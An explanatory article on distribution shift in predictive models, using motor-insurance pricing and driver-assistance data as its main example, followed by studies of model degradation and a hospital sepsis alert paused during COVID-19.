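# Distribution shift in deployed models: when historical training data stop representing present conditions

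## What does it mean for training data to stop representing the present?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data it receives in use. Insurers, banks, hospitals and online shops fit such models to past records and apply them to new customers and patients. This practice assumes that old and new records are independent draws from the same distribution, which statisticians abbreviate as IID (independent and identically distributed). When the environment changes, the assumption fails. The model still returns plausible numbers, but some are now wrong, and the output does not show which ones.

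### How a model learns from records

A supervised model takes inputs X (a driver's age, the pixels of a photograph) and predicts an outcome Y (the number of claims, the animal in the picture). Training requires past records that contain both. Loss measures how far predictions miss outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over those records. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that this average stands in for the expected loss over the whole population, which nobody can normally observe. The substitution works only if the records resemble the population.

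Motor insurance makes a compact example. Claim frequency is the number of claims per insured vehicle-year, and claim severity is the average cost per claim. Their product is the pure premium, the expected claims cost per vehicle-year. A frequency of 0.08 and a severity of $5,000 give a pure premium of $400. The standard pricing tool is the generalized linear model, or GLM, which Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, set out in its usual pricing form:

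ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ

Here μ is the expected outcome, each x is a rating factor such as age, and each β is a fitted coefficient that a person can read and change. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so each factor multiplies the prediction. If the base frequency is 0.05 and the coefficient for drivers under 30 is 1.386, the model predicts 0.05 × e^1.386, or about 0.20, for those drivers.

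A neural network also maps inputs to predictions, but it does so through layers of intermediate calculation, which training adjusts together. The internal features these layers compute from the inputs are the network's representation. Usually no single number in the network stands for "under 30", so an analyst can't correct the age effect by editing one entry.

### Random held-out samples and out-of-time tests

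A flexible model can reproduce chance patterns in its training records, so analysts test it on records it was not trained on. Goldburd and colleagues give 60/40 and 70/30 as typical splits between training and test data. Cross-validation repeats this test with different splits. For example, the analyst divides the records into seven folds, trains the model on six, tests it on the seventh, and rotates until each fold has been the test set.

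Testing a model on a random split of historical data cannot reveal later change. A random tenth of the records from 2019 to 2023 has roughly the same mix of customers, and the same relation between customers and claims, as the other nine tenths. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with age. If most policyholders in one fold are over 30, the same is likely true of every fold, and the cross-validated error describes a portfolio of mostly older drivers. If the insurer then adopts the model, and prices rise for older drivers and fall for younger ones, the new customers may be quite unlike those in the test folds. The insurer's own model will have caused that shift. The damage is worst when the model has a large error on a small segment. The error barely affects the average during testing, but if the new price is too low,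 that segment will grow.

An out-of-time test trains the model on earlier years and tests it on later ones. Goldburd and colleagues consider it especially important where one event affects many policyholders. A windstorm, for example, produces many claims in one area. A random split puts some of those claims in the training set and some in the test set, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Splitting by date largely removes that overlap and tests the model on whatever changed between the two periods, though it can't test the model on changes that haven't happened yet.

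### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. It factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the inputs, which a predictive model tries to estimate. P(Y) is the overall share of each outcome, and P(X|Y) describes the inputs typical of each outcome. The joint distribution is the product of either pair, so if it changes, at least one factor in each pair must have changed too.

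In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons of them. A cartoon dog is still a dog, so the right answer for any given picture hasn't changed, but the model may do badly because it wasn't trained on cartoons. Chalk and colleagues regard well-fitted GLMs as generally robust to a changing mix of business, such as a growing share of young drivers, but only within limits. An insurer that used to exclude coastal homes can't expect its old model to price them accurately.

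In **label shift**, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. This is a natural assumption when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with an illness and 10% of people without it. When 10% of patients have the illness, the probability that a patient with the symptom is ill is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If an epidemic raises that share to 30% and the symptom rates stay the same, the probability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%.

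In **concept drift**, P(Y|X) changes because the relation between X and Y has itself changed. A photograph of a particular jacket might deserve the label "fashionable" one year and not the next. Label shift also changes P(Y|X), as the epidemic example shows, but *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) characterises concept drift by a change in both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), so correcting the outcome shares alone won't repair the model. P(X) may not change. In Dive into Deep Learning's extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same, so inspecting the pictures could not reveal the change.

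The vocabulary is a mess, and the same word can mean different things in neighbouring papers.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Mix of inputs | Outcome given inputs | Virtual drift, data drift, population drift |
| Label shift | Shares of outcomes | Inputs given outcome | Prior probability shift, target shift, global drift |
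| Concept drift | Outcome given inputs | Possibly the mix of inputs | Real drift, concept shift, model drift |

"Dataset shift" is another name for distribution shift in general. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) use "concept drift" just as broadly, to mean any change in the distribution that generates the data, and note that other authors reserve "concept shift" for sudden changes. Strictly, "virtual drift" means any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes.

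Real changes are rarely pure covariate shift or pure label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that assuming either one alone is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that includes both. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), which deals with estimating the shares of outcomes in a population, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, so an analyst also has to know something about the mechanism, such as that diseases cause symptoms.

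How a shift is classified also depends on what the records contain. Suppose claims depend on age and annual mileage, but the insurer records only age. The claim frequency it observes at each age is then an average over high-mileage and low-mileage drivers, and that average falls if people start to drive less. If the records included mileage, this would be covariate shift, because the relation of claims to age and mileage together is constant. But the correct prediction at each age is now lower, which is concept drift for a model that uses only age. Leaving driver-assistance equipment out of the records would have the same effect. González and colleagues describe a similar case in marine ecology, where researchers group plankton species into broad classes. When one species becomes more common, the typical appearance of its class changes. If the researchers had counted by species, they would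 have seen only label shift.

### When the mix alone changes the error

A rise in average error does not prove that a model's predictions have got worse. A model might correctly predict the claim frequency of two groups of drivers, one with more frequent claims than the other. Its predictions would still differ from individual drivers' claim counts, which vary by chance. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption for claim numbers, the expected squared error of a correct prediction equals the claim frequency. The average squared error is therefore expected to rise if the group with more frequent claims becomes a larger share of drivers, even though both predictions are still correct.

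| | Predicted and true frequency | Expected squared error | Share in training period | Share now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers 30 and over | 0.05 | 0.05 | 80% | 50% |
| Drivers under 30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20% | 50% |
| Average squared error | | | 0.080 | 0.125 |

The average error has risen by 56%, but every driver gets the same correct prediction as before, so refitting the model would not help. Conversely, a drift towards easy cases can lower the average error while the model gets worse within each group. This is a reason to examine errors by group before concluding that the model is at fault.

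### Calibration and discrimination

A single error figure also mixes two properties that matter separately, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its average predictions match the observed averages, overall and within groups. If it predicts probabilities, the event should occur in 30% of the cases given a 30% prediction. Discrimination is the ability to rank higher risks above lower ones. One common measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Insurers also use the Gini score, which economists use to measure income inequality. The analyst sorts policies from lowest to highest predicted cost and measures how unevenly the actual losses are distributed along that order.

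A simpler method is to compare the extremes. In an example by Goldburd and colleagues, the tenth of policies that an existing rating plan ranked cheapest cost 0.55 times the average, and the tenth it ranked most expensive cost 1.30 times the average. A new model discriminated better between cheap and expensive policies, with corresponding figures of 0.40 and 1.60.

A model can lose either calibration or the ability to rank without losing the other. In the two-group example, the model predicts claim frequencies of 0.05 and 0.20. If safer roads cut every driver's claims by a fifth, the true frequencies become 0.04 and 0.16. All predictions are now 25% too high, but the ranking is unchanged. If instead the insurer stops covering drivers under 30, the model is still perfectly calibrated for the remaining drivers, but they all have the same score, so it can no longer rank them.

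The overall average can also hide errors. Suppose the portfolio is half young and half older drivers, and both groups come to have a frequency of 0.125. The average predicted frequency still matches the observed average, but the model overstates the younger group's frequency by 60% and understates the older group's by 60%. An insurer that looked only at the average would not notice the problem until overcharged younger drivers began to leave.

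### The tempo of change

Hinder and colleagues define drift by treating each record as having a time stamp. A source is free of drift exactly when the data are statistically independent of the time stamp. Concept drift, in the narrower sense, means that the outcome still depends on time once the inputs are known.

They then distinguish several patterns. Abrupt drift suddenly replaces one distribution with another. In credit scoring, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common example. Incremental drift moves smoothly, as when a traffic camera's images slowly degrade because its lens is wearing. In gradual drift, as Hinder and colleagues use the term, old and new distributions coexist for a while in changing proportions, much as new cars replace old ones on the road. Recurring drift brings an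 old distribution back, as with seasonal shopping, where a shop's recommendation system may keep offering Santa hats after Christmas. Some shocks also reverse. Chalk and colleagues suggest that the relative risks of different occupations may have changed during COVID-19, which would make pandemic years a doubtful guide to later ones.

Slow change is easy to miss because a model fitted to several years of data averages over them. If the true multiplier for young drivers climbs steadily from 3 to 5 over five years, a GLM with one coefficient for the whole period will estimate it at about 4. That is about right for the middle year but too low for the latest, and the gap will widen next year if the climb continues.

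### Noise, faulty data and overfitting

Claim counts vary from year to year even when the true frequency stays the same. Under the Poisson model, a portfolio of 10,000 vehicle-years with a true frequency of 0.08 produces 800 claims on average, with a standard deviation of about 28. Roughly one year in three will fall outside the range from 772 to 828 by chance, so a year with 840 claims is weak evidence of shift. The same 5% excess in a portfolio a hundred times larger would be very hard to attribute to chance.

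Faults in the data pipeline can look like a change in the world. Chalk and colleagues describe a coding error in aviation data in which the training file stores the manufacturer Cessna as 1 and Piper as 2, and a later file reverses the codes. The aircraft are the same, but the model now applies each manufacturer's risk to the other. Outside vendors can cause subtler problems. A company that scores the condition of roofs may update its own model, after which a score of 7 no longer means what it meant in the historical records. Formally, these cases are also distribution shift, since the joint distribution of recorded inputs and outcomes has changed, and Hinder and colleagues count changes in sensors among the causes of drift. Unlike a change in the world, though, a coding error calls for fixing the codes, since retraining on a mixture of old and new codes would only hide the error.

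Overfitting is present from a model's first day in use. It occurs when the model fits random noise in its training records as if it were a lasting pattern, and it shows up as a gap between the training score and the score on a random held-out sample. Chalk and colleagues fitted a generalized linear model to aircraft accident data and measured the share of deviance explained, a counterpart of R² for such models. It averaged 0.156 on the training folds and 0.140 on the held-out folds, a gap that was not caused by the passage of time. Shift shows up as a difference between a random held-out sample from the training period and data from a later period, provided that the difference is larger than chance would produce and the codes in the data still mean the same thing.

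## How has driver-assistance technology changed motor-insurance claims?

Cars with automatic braking cause fewer insurance claims than similar cars without it, but their average claim costs more. An insurer's records reflect this gradually, because drivers replace their cars slowly. Most of the evidence comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body under the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). US motor insurers fund both institutes, and the companies that supply HLDI with data represent 85% of the country's private passenger market.

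### What the systems do

Automatic emergency braking, or AEB, measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with radar, a laser or a camera. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) describes Mazda's version, which flashes and sounds a warning if a collision looks likely. If a collision is imminent, the system brakes the car, or adds force if the driver is already braking. Versions from model year 2018 onwards also react to pedestrians. Rear AEB does the same for a car reversing at walking pace. Other systems warn of vehicles in the blind spot, or steer the car back when it drifts out of its lane.

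Most of the crashes that front AEB prevents are rear-end collisions. In *ADAS and Automated Driving*, a presentation to insurance regulators, Moore (2025) attributed 41% of vehicle-damage estimates to these crashes. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), which draws on equipment records and police reports covering 98 million vehicles, reports that AEB reduces them by about half. A system that halved these crashes and did nothing else would remove about a fifth of vehicle-damage claims.

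According to IIHS, systems that step in during an emergency reduce claims, but there is little evidence that partial automation does. Partial automation continuously steers the car and keeps its distance from the one in front. It is used mainly on motorways, and most drivers switch it on only occasionally. An insurer that records "driver assistance" in a single yes-or-no field could not distinguish between the two kinds of system.

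### How quickly the fleet changes

Almost every new car in the US has front automatic emergency braking (AEB). Twenty carmakers voluntarily agreed to fit it to nearly all their light vehicles, and all twenty had done so by August 2023, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Vehicle Manufacturers Fulfilled Autonomous Braking Pledge* (2024). But the US fleet is replaced slowly. The National Safety Council gives the average age of a US passenger vehicle as 12.8 years, and Actuarial Review's *The Shifting Vehicle Fleet* reports annual production of about 15 million cars, compared with a fleet of almost 300 million.

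HLDI estimates how many registered vehicles have each feature by combining registration data with data on each model's equipment. HLDI's *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (2020) put front AEB at 8% of the fleet in 2019. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2022) put it at 18% in 2021, and the 2023 and 2024 editions put it at 23% in 2022 and 28% in 2023, a rise of about five percentage points a year. In its latest forecast, from May 2025, HLDI predicts that 55% of registered vehicles will have front AEB by 2029, according to the National Safety Council. In the 2024 edition, HLDI did not expect the share to reach 95% until 2045.

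US regulation may change the quality of AEB more than the number of cars that have it. In May 2024, NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, issued a final rule requiring AEB on all new passenger vehicles by September 2029. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the systems must work at high speeds and detect pedestrians in the dark, where IIHS had found existing ones weak. Carmakers challenged the rule in court through the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025). In April 2026, Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) described the stricter standards as still on their way.

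Electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, is an older example of how slowly a mandated feature spreads through the vehicles on the road. It first appeared in model year 1995 and became compulsory on new light vehicles in September 2011. By 2023 it was standard or optional on 80% of registered vehicles, and HLDI expects 95% in 2034.

### Fewer claims, but larger ones

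The two most relevant types of cover are collision, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own car in a crash, and property damage liability (PDL), which pays for damage the policyholder causes to other people's vehicles and property. *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (Moore, 2026) reports an HLDI comparison of otherwise identical 2017–22 vehicles with and without a bundle of driver-assistance features.

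| Equipped vehicles relative to unequipped | Collision | PDL |
|---|---|---|
| Claim frequency | about 10% lower | almost 40% lower |
| Claim severity | about 10% higher | about 15% higher |
| Overall losses | about 5% lower | almost 30% lower |

Overall losses are the same as the pure premium. The rounded collision figures don't quite multiply to the overall change, since 0.90 × 1.10 is 0.99, a fall of only 1%. The saving on collision cover is small enough for rounding to matter, but the saving on PDL is not in doubt.

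HLDI's Mazda study covers 11.3 million insured vehicle-years for model years 2015 to 2023. HLDI fitted one generalized linear model for claim frequency and another for claim severity, much as an insurer would for pricing. Both models include an indicator for each bundle of features, along with vehicle series, model year, calendar year, state, traffic density, deductible, and the driver's age group, gender and marital status.

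| Mazda bundle | Collision frequency | Collision overall losses | PDL frequency | PDL overall losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: front AEB with collision warning | −3% | about 0 | −13% | −10% |
| C: A plus adaptive cruise control, lane warning and steering, high-beam assist | −5% | −3% | −19% | −21% |
| D: C plus pedestrian detection | −16% | −14% (not significant) | −30% | −33% |
| F: D plus driver-attention alert and rear AEB | −17% | −11% (not significant) | −39% | −37% |

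The average US car has 2.0 PDL claims per 100 vehicle-years, according to HLDI's *Property damage liability* (2025), so a 39% reduction would mean about eight fewer claims a year for every thousand cars. Part of the improvement from bundle A to bundle F comes from better versions of AEB on newer cars rather than from the added features. HLDI can't always separate the effects of features sold together, because its insurance data don't record the type of crash. Rear AEB does appear to add a lot, and low-speed parking incidents make up most insurance claims, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). But bundle F accounts for only 2% of the vehicle-years in the study, so its 39% is less certain than the figures for more common bundles.

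### Why the average claim costs more

Sensor prices are the obvious cause of higher severity. Sensors sit in bumpers and windscreens, where crashes damage them, and replacements often need calibration. The added expense can explain why collision claims cost more, because collision cover pays to repair the equipped car itself.

The cost of repairing sensors on cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) can't explain the 15% rise in the severity of property damage liability (PDL) claims. PDL pays for the other car, and as Moore points out, a driver with AEB is no more likely than anyone else to hit a car full of sensors. He attributes the rise to AEB preventing many cheap low-speed crashes. The remaining crashes are more serious on average, so the average claim is larger even if the cost of repairing any given damage is the same.

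HLDI counted Mazda claims separately in low, middle and high cost ranges. The early bundles of driver-assistance features (A to C) slightly reduced low- and mid-cost collision claims, while high-cost collision claims became more frequent. HLDI suggests that the early systems did little about high-speed crashes and made damaged cars more expensive to repair. Bundles D to F reduced collision claims in all three ranges.

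The effect on severity therefore depends on which crashes a system prevents, and an insurer can't assume that severity rises whenever frequency falls. Actuarial Review describes systems that work at higher speeds and slow a car without stopping it in time, turning a mid-speed crash into a low-speed one and adding to the number of cheap claims. PDL severity in the Mazda study changed little, with estimates for the bundles ranging from about 5% lower to 4% higher, and only the increase for bundle A was statistically significant.

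### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose unequipped cars have a claim frequency of 0.060 and a severity of $5,000, while equipped cars have a frequency of 0.045 and a severity of $5,500. The pure premium is $300 for an unequipped car and $247.50 for an equipped one. An insurer fits a model without equipment data when 10% of its cars are equipped, then leaves it unchanged until 60% are. At the rate HLDI has measured, that increase would take about ten years.

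| | 10% equipped (model fitted) | 60% equipped | Error of the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim frequency | 0.0585 | 0.0510 | 15% too high |
| Claim severity | $5,038 | $5,265 | 4% too low |
| Pure premium | $294.75 | $268.50 | 10% too high |

The insurer has to weight average severity by each group's share of claims rather than its share of cars. Equipped cars crash less often, so when they make up 60% of cars, they account for only 53% of claims.

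The errors in frequency and severity partly cancel, so the error in the pure premium understates the error in the frequency model. The pure premium also doesn't show who is paying too much. The unchanged price of $294.75 is 19% too high for an equipped car and 2% too low for an unequipped one.

In the example, the average claim can rise from $5,000 to $5,500 without any repair becoming more expensive. A thousand cars without automatic emergency braking (AEB) produce 60 claims that cost $300,000 in total, and a thousand cars with it produce 45 claims that cost $247,500. If AEB prevented 15 claims of $3,500 each, the remaining 45 would average $5,500.

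### Why missing equipment data looks like concept drift

In the example, claim frequency and severity stay the same for cars with the equipment and for cars without it. If the insurer records which cars have the equipment, it faces only covariate shift. A GLM with an equipment factor of 0.75 for frequency and 1.10 for severity would give the right price whether 10% or 60% of cars were equipped.

Without equipment data, the model can only predict an average over both kinds of car, just as a model without mileage averages over high-mileage and low-mileage drivers. For drivers and cars with recorded details x, the frequency is

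f(x) = (1 − s) f₀(x) + s f₁(x)

where f₀ is the frequency without the equipment, f₁ is the frequency with it, and s is the share of these cars that have it. As s rises, f(x) falls for the same x, so the model faces concept drift although f₀ and f₁ are constant.

Insurers often can't tell which driver-assistance features a car has, because its vehicle identification number (VIN) identifies the model but may not reveal which options the buyer chose. HLDI had to ask Mazda for a list of equipped vehicles, and Actuarial Review calls the missing information an "operational blind spot" for the industry. In 2023, HLDI found that front AEB was standard on 20.6% of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7%, and estimated that 28% of all registered vehicles had it. This implies that slightly under half of the cars for which AEB was optional had it, so knowing that it was optional gives an insurer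 little help in telling whether a particular car has it.

Vehicle age is a poor indicator of whether a car has front automatic emergency braking (AEB). Among three-year-old cars, front AEB was standard on 6% of vehicle series in 2018 (model year 2015) and 78% in 2026 (model year 2023). A pricing model that uses vehicle age will therefore have an outdated coefficient for three-year-old cars. Using model year avoids this problem for cars already in the data, but an insurer has no past claims from which to estimate the effect of next year's models.

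Recording a car's equipment won't remove all concept drift, because both the equipment and drivers' use of it change. MITRE's study found that AEB works better in newer cars, so a factor estimated on 2015 models would understate the benefit for 2023 models. According to Moore, observers at dealerships found lane departure systems switched on in an average of 51% of cars in a 2018 study and 87% in a 2024 study. The same "lane departure prevention" field could therefore correspond to a larger reduction in claims in 2024 because more drivers were using the system.

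A software update can also change the risk of a car that is already insured. CollisionWeek reported in August 2024 that an update had lowered the theft rate of Hyundai and Kia vehicles. Updates that affect theft claims create the same problem for a pricing model as those that affect crash claims, because the VIN does not change when the owner installs the update.

### Younger drivers benefit more

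Before driver assistance, claim frequency was highest for drivers aged 16 to 19, lowest for people in their sixties, and higher again in old age, according to HLDI's *Insurance losses by age* (2007), which covered vehicles from model years 2002–04. Driver assistance reduces claims by a different percentage at each age, so it changes the shape of the curve of claim frequency by age as well as its level.

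HLDI compared equipped and unequipped Honda, Kia and Subaru vehicles. Claims Journal's *Advanced Safety Equipment Slashes Young Driver Claim Rates More Than Half* (2021) gives these reductions in PDL claim frequency:

| | Under 25 | 25 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia Drive Wise | 57% | 41% | 31% |
| Subaru EyeSight | 21% | 18.5% | 6% |
| Honda collision and lane warnings | 17% | 11.5% | 3% |

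Young drivers have more front-to-rear and run-off-road crashes, which these systems can help prevent. IIHS's *Insurance data show bigger benefits for young drivers from crash avoidance tech* (2021) cautions that the youngest group was also the smallest sample, and that HLDI could not measure how often each age group switched the systems off. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same pattern appeared across three carmakers. A later HLDI update on the Honda Accord again found the largest PDL and injury benefits for the youngest drivers. The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction. Kia's figures are far larger than the others, partly because Drive Wise includes more features.

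Suppose drivers under 25 in unequipped cars have twice the PDL frequency of drivers aged 25 to 64. With Kia's reductions, the ratio in equipped cars would be 2 × 0.43 / 0.59, or about 1.46. If the equipped share rose from 10% to 60% in both age groups, the ratio across all cars would fall from 1.97 to 1.75. With Subaru's reductions, the ratio in equipped cars would be 1.94, so the age curve would hardly change. The frequency for drivers over 65 would rise relative to that for drivers aged 25 to 64, because the older drivers' claims fall by less.

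A separate equipment factor in a GLM does not solve this, because it applies the same percentage reduction at every age. If the insurer used the 41% reduction for everyone with Drive Wise, it would overstate the PDL frequency of equipped drivers under 25 by 37%. The model needs an interaction term, an extra coefficient for young drivers in equipped cars.

### When a rival prices by equipment

An insurer that charges everyone the average price can lose customers whose cars have driver assistance to a rival that knows which cars have it. Because these customers cost less to insure than they pay, the insurer is left with those who cost more, a problem economists call adverse selection.

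The illustrative portfolio now has 600 equipped and 400 unequipped cars. The insurer has refitted its model and charges everyone the correct average cost of $268.50, ignoring expenses and profit. A rival charges $247.50 for equipped cars and $300 for unequipped ones. Each year, half of the insurer's remaining equipped customers leave, while its unequipped customers stay because the rival would charge them more. The insurer resets its price each year to the previous year's average cost.

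| Year | Equipped cars | Unequipped cars | Price | True cost per car | Loss per car | Claim frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | $268.50 | $268.50 | $0 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | $268.50 | $277.50 | $9.00 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 150 | 400 | $277.50 | $285.68 | $8.18 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 75 | 400 | $285.68 | $291.71 | $6.03 | 0.058 |

Annual refitting doesn't help much because the price is always a year behind, and each increase gives the remaining equipped customers a stronger reason to leave. Real customers shop around less readily, so the process would probably be slower.

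The insurer's claim frequency rises by 13% in three years, even though the frequency in the national fleet is falling and no individual car has become riskier. An analyst who had the insurer's records but no equipment data might conclude that driving had become more dangerous.

### What else could explain the differences

HLDI does not assign equipment at random. People who pay for safety features may be more careful drivers, and better-equipped cars often differ in other ways. For example, the Kia Sportage trim with Drive Wise cost about $9,000 more than the cheapest version and had a more powerful engine and all-wheel drive, according to Claims Journal. HLDI adjusts for many characteristics of drivers and cars, but it can't observe how careful a driver is. HLDI's *Impact of Honda Accord collision avoidance features on claim frequency* (2021) raises the possibility that other differences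 between the vehicles explained one feature's apparent benefit.

One result in the Mazda study gives a rough idea of how large such errors might be. Cars with Traffic Sign Recognition, which shows speed limits and other signs to the driver, had 6% more PDL claims, a statistically significant difference. The display itself seems unlikely to cause crashes. If the 6% comes from other differences between the cars, the reductions of a few per cent that HLDI found for some minor features could too, though a 39% reduction would be much harder to explain this way.

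Mistakes in the equipment data probably bias the estimate in the opposite direction. HLDI assumed that any vehicle missing from Mazda's list had none of the features. If some of those cars had AEB, the comparison group was safer than a truly unequipped group, and the estimated benefit is too small.

Inflation and the pandemic are bigger problems for an insurer that compares its own claims over time. Moore cites official figures in which average repair prices have risen by more than 40% since 2020, and blames larger vehicles, complex headlights and luxury features as well as sensors. The median collision claim for a Mazda rose from $1,767 in 2014 to $4,750 in 2024. An insurer would be badly wrong to attribute all of such a rise to driver assistance. HLDI includes calendar year in its models, which removes the effect of changes that affect equipped and unequipped cars equally. That adjustment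 would not remove a pandemic effect that was larger for owners of newer cars, for instance if they were more likely to work from home.

### How much of the old data is still useful?

If the insurer can identify cars without AEB, their old claims remain a reasonable guide to the claim frequency of such cars today. In the worked example they would be a perfect guide, because f₀ never changes. In practice f₀ may change, because the cars that still lack AEB are getting older and may have changed owners.

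The cost of those claims is less stable. Unequipped cars increasingly hit cars that have sensors, and the unequipped car's PDL cover has to pay for the damaged sensors. PDL severity can therefore rise even for a policyholder whose own car has no driver assistance. Old claim costs also need to be adjusted for inflation. The ratio between equipped and unequipped severity is likely to stay accurate longer than either dollar amount, since general inflation affects both.

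Old claims from equipped cars need more care. Many involve cars with early AEB systems, which the Mazda results suggest prevented far fewer claims than current ones. There may also be too few claims to show how the effect varies with driver age. At the claim frequency in the example, a portfolio of 100,000 vehicle-years with 10% equipped cars would contain about 450 claims from equipped cars. The standard error of their claim frequency would be about 5%, small enough to detect a 25% reduction. If a tenth of those cars had drivers under 25, only about 45 claims would come from young drivers, and the standard error would be about 15%, too large to show a difference between age groups as small as Honda's or Subaru's.

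In newer data, by contrast, cars without the technology can be scarce. After pedestrian-detecting AEB became standard on Mazdas in model year 2019, HLDI had so few comparable cars without it that its estimates for injury claims became very imprecise. An insurer can still estimate what a new equipped car costs to insure, but it is harder to tell how much of that cost is due to the equipment. The insurer needs to know this to combine the new records with older ones.

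## How much accuracy do deployed models lose as conditions change?

Models don't lose accuracy at a standard rate. Some predict as well after several years as on their first day, while others become inaccurate within weeks. A drop in accuracy can also have causes other than an outdated model. The model may have been weak from the start, its users may have overridden it, or the later data may be harder for any model to predict.

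### What the 91% figure counts

The widely quoted statistic that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They paired each of 32 datasets with four types of model and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs.

| Industry | What the models predicted | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Departure delays at US airports | 15 |
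| Finance | Next-day closing prices of large US companies' shares | 11 |
| Hospitals | Patients' waits for examinations at outpatient facilities | 4 |
| Weather | Next-day temperature and humidity in Basel | 2 |

The simplest of the four model types was ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large coefficients. Two others used decision trees. A random forest averages many separate trees, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The fourth was a neural network. Vela and colleagues kept only model-dataset pairs that predicted well when trained, with a cross-validated R² between 0.7 and 0.9. They also chose data without abrupt changes, so the study covers slow decline in good models, not shocks such as a pandemic.

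To imitate deployment, they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They repeated this 20,000 times with different dates and delays. For each run they calculated the relative error

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 1 means that the error hasn't changed, and a value of 2 means that it has doubled.

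The 91% is the share of pairs that degraded, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lost. Vela and colleagues don't report how much the error had to increase for a pair to count as degraded, or what the average increase was. Elsewhere they treat a model as accurate while its relative error is below 2, but they apply that limit to only two sample datasets. The 91% also isn't an estimate for deployed models in general. Nearly half the datasets cover US airports, which share airlines and weather systems, so the 128 results are far from independent.

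A model's error can also rise because the values it predicts get larger. Suppose a model's predictions of a share price are typically off by 2%. The typical error is $1 when the price is $50 and $2 when it is $100. The squared error quadruples, although the percentage error is unchanged.

Vela and colleagues conclude that "AI aging" is separate from data drift, because some models stayed accurate on drifting data and others failed on data that looked stable. Drift doesn't have to harm a model. But a trained model is a fixed function, so if new records came from the same joint distribution whatever their date, its expected error on them would be the same at every age. An error that keeps rising therefore suggests distribution shift, even if a plot of the outcome looks steady. The earliest tests used data that touched or slightly overlapped the training period, and records from neighbouring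 days tend to be alike, so an early rise could also mean that the first tests understated the error.

Measured decay also depends on when a model is tested. Some models' errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle, so a model could appear to have decayed seriously after six months but not at all after twelve. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger swings in error than the same network trained on a full year. Other models' typical error stayed reasonable while the gap between their better and worse results widened.

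*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) proposes measuring the instability of credit-risk models by the average absolute year-to-year change in AUC, plus the same for calibration error. A model whose AUC alternates between 0.68 and 0.72 has the same average AUC as one that stays at 0.70, but it would be much harder for a lender to rely on.

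### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The University of Michigan's hospital used the score to alert staff and switched the alerts off in April 2020.

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to spurious alerts that arose because the pandemic changed the patient population. They write that this shift fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This would be concept drift, because when many patients have a fever from COVID-19, the same temperature is weaker evidence of a bacterial infection. The letter is a first-hand account, since one of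 its authors chairs the hospital committee that made the decision, but it contains no measurements of the model's accuracy.

According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong and colleagues then counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's.

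| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Alerts as a share of patients | 9% | 21% | |

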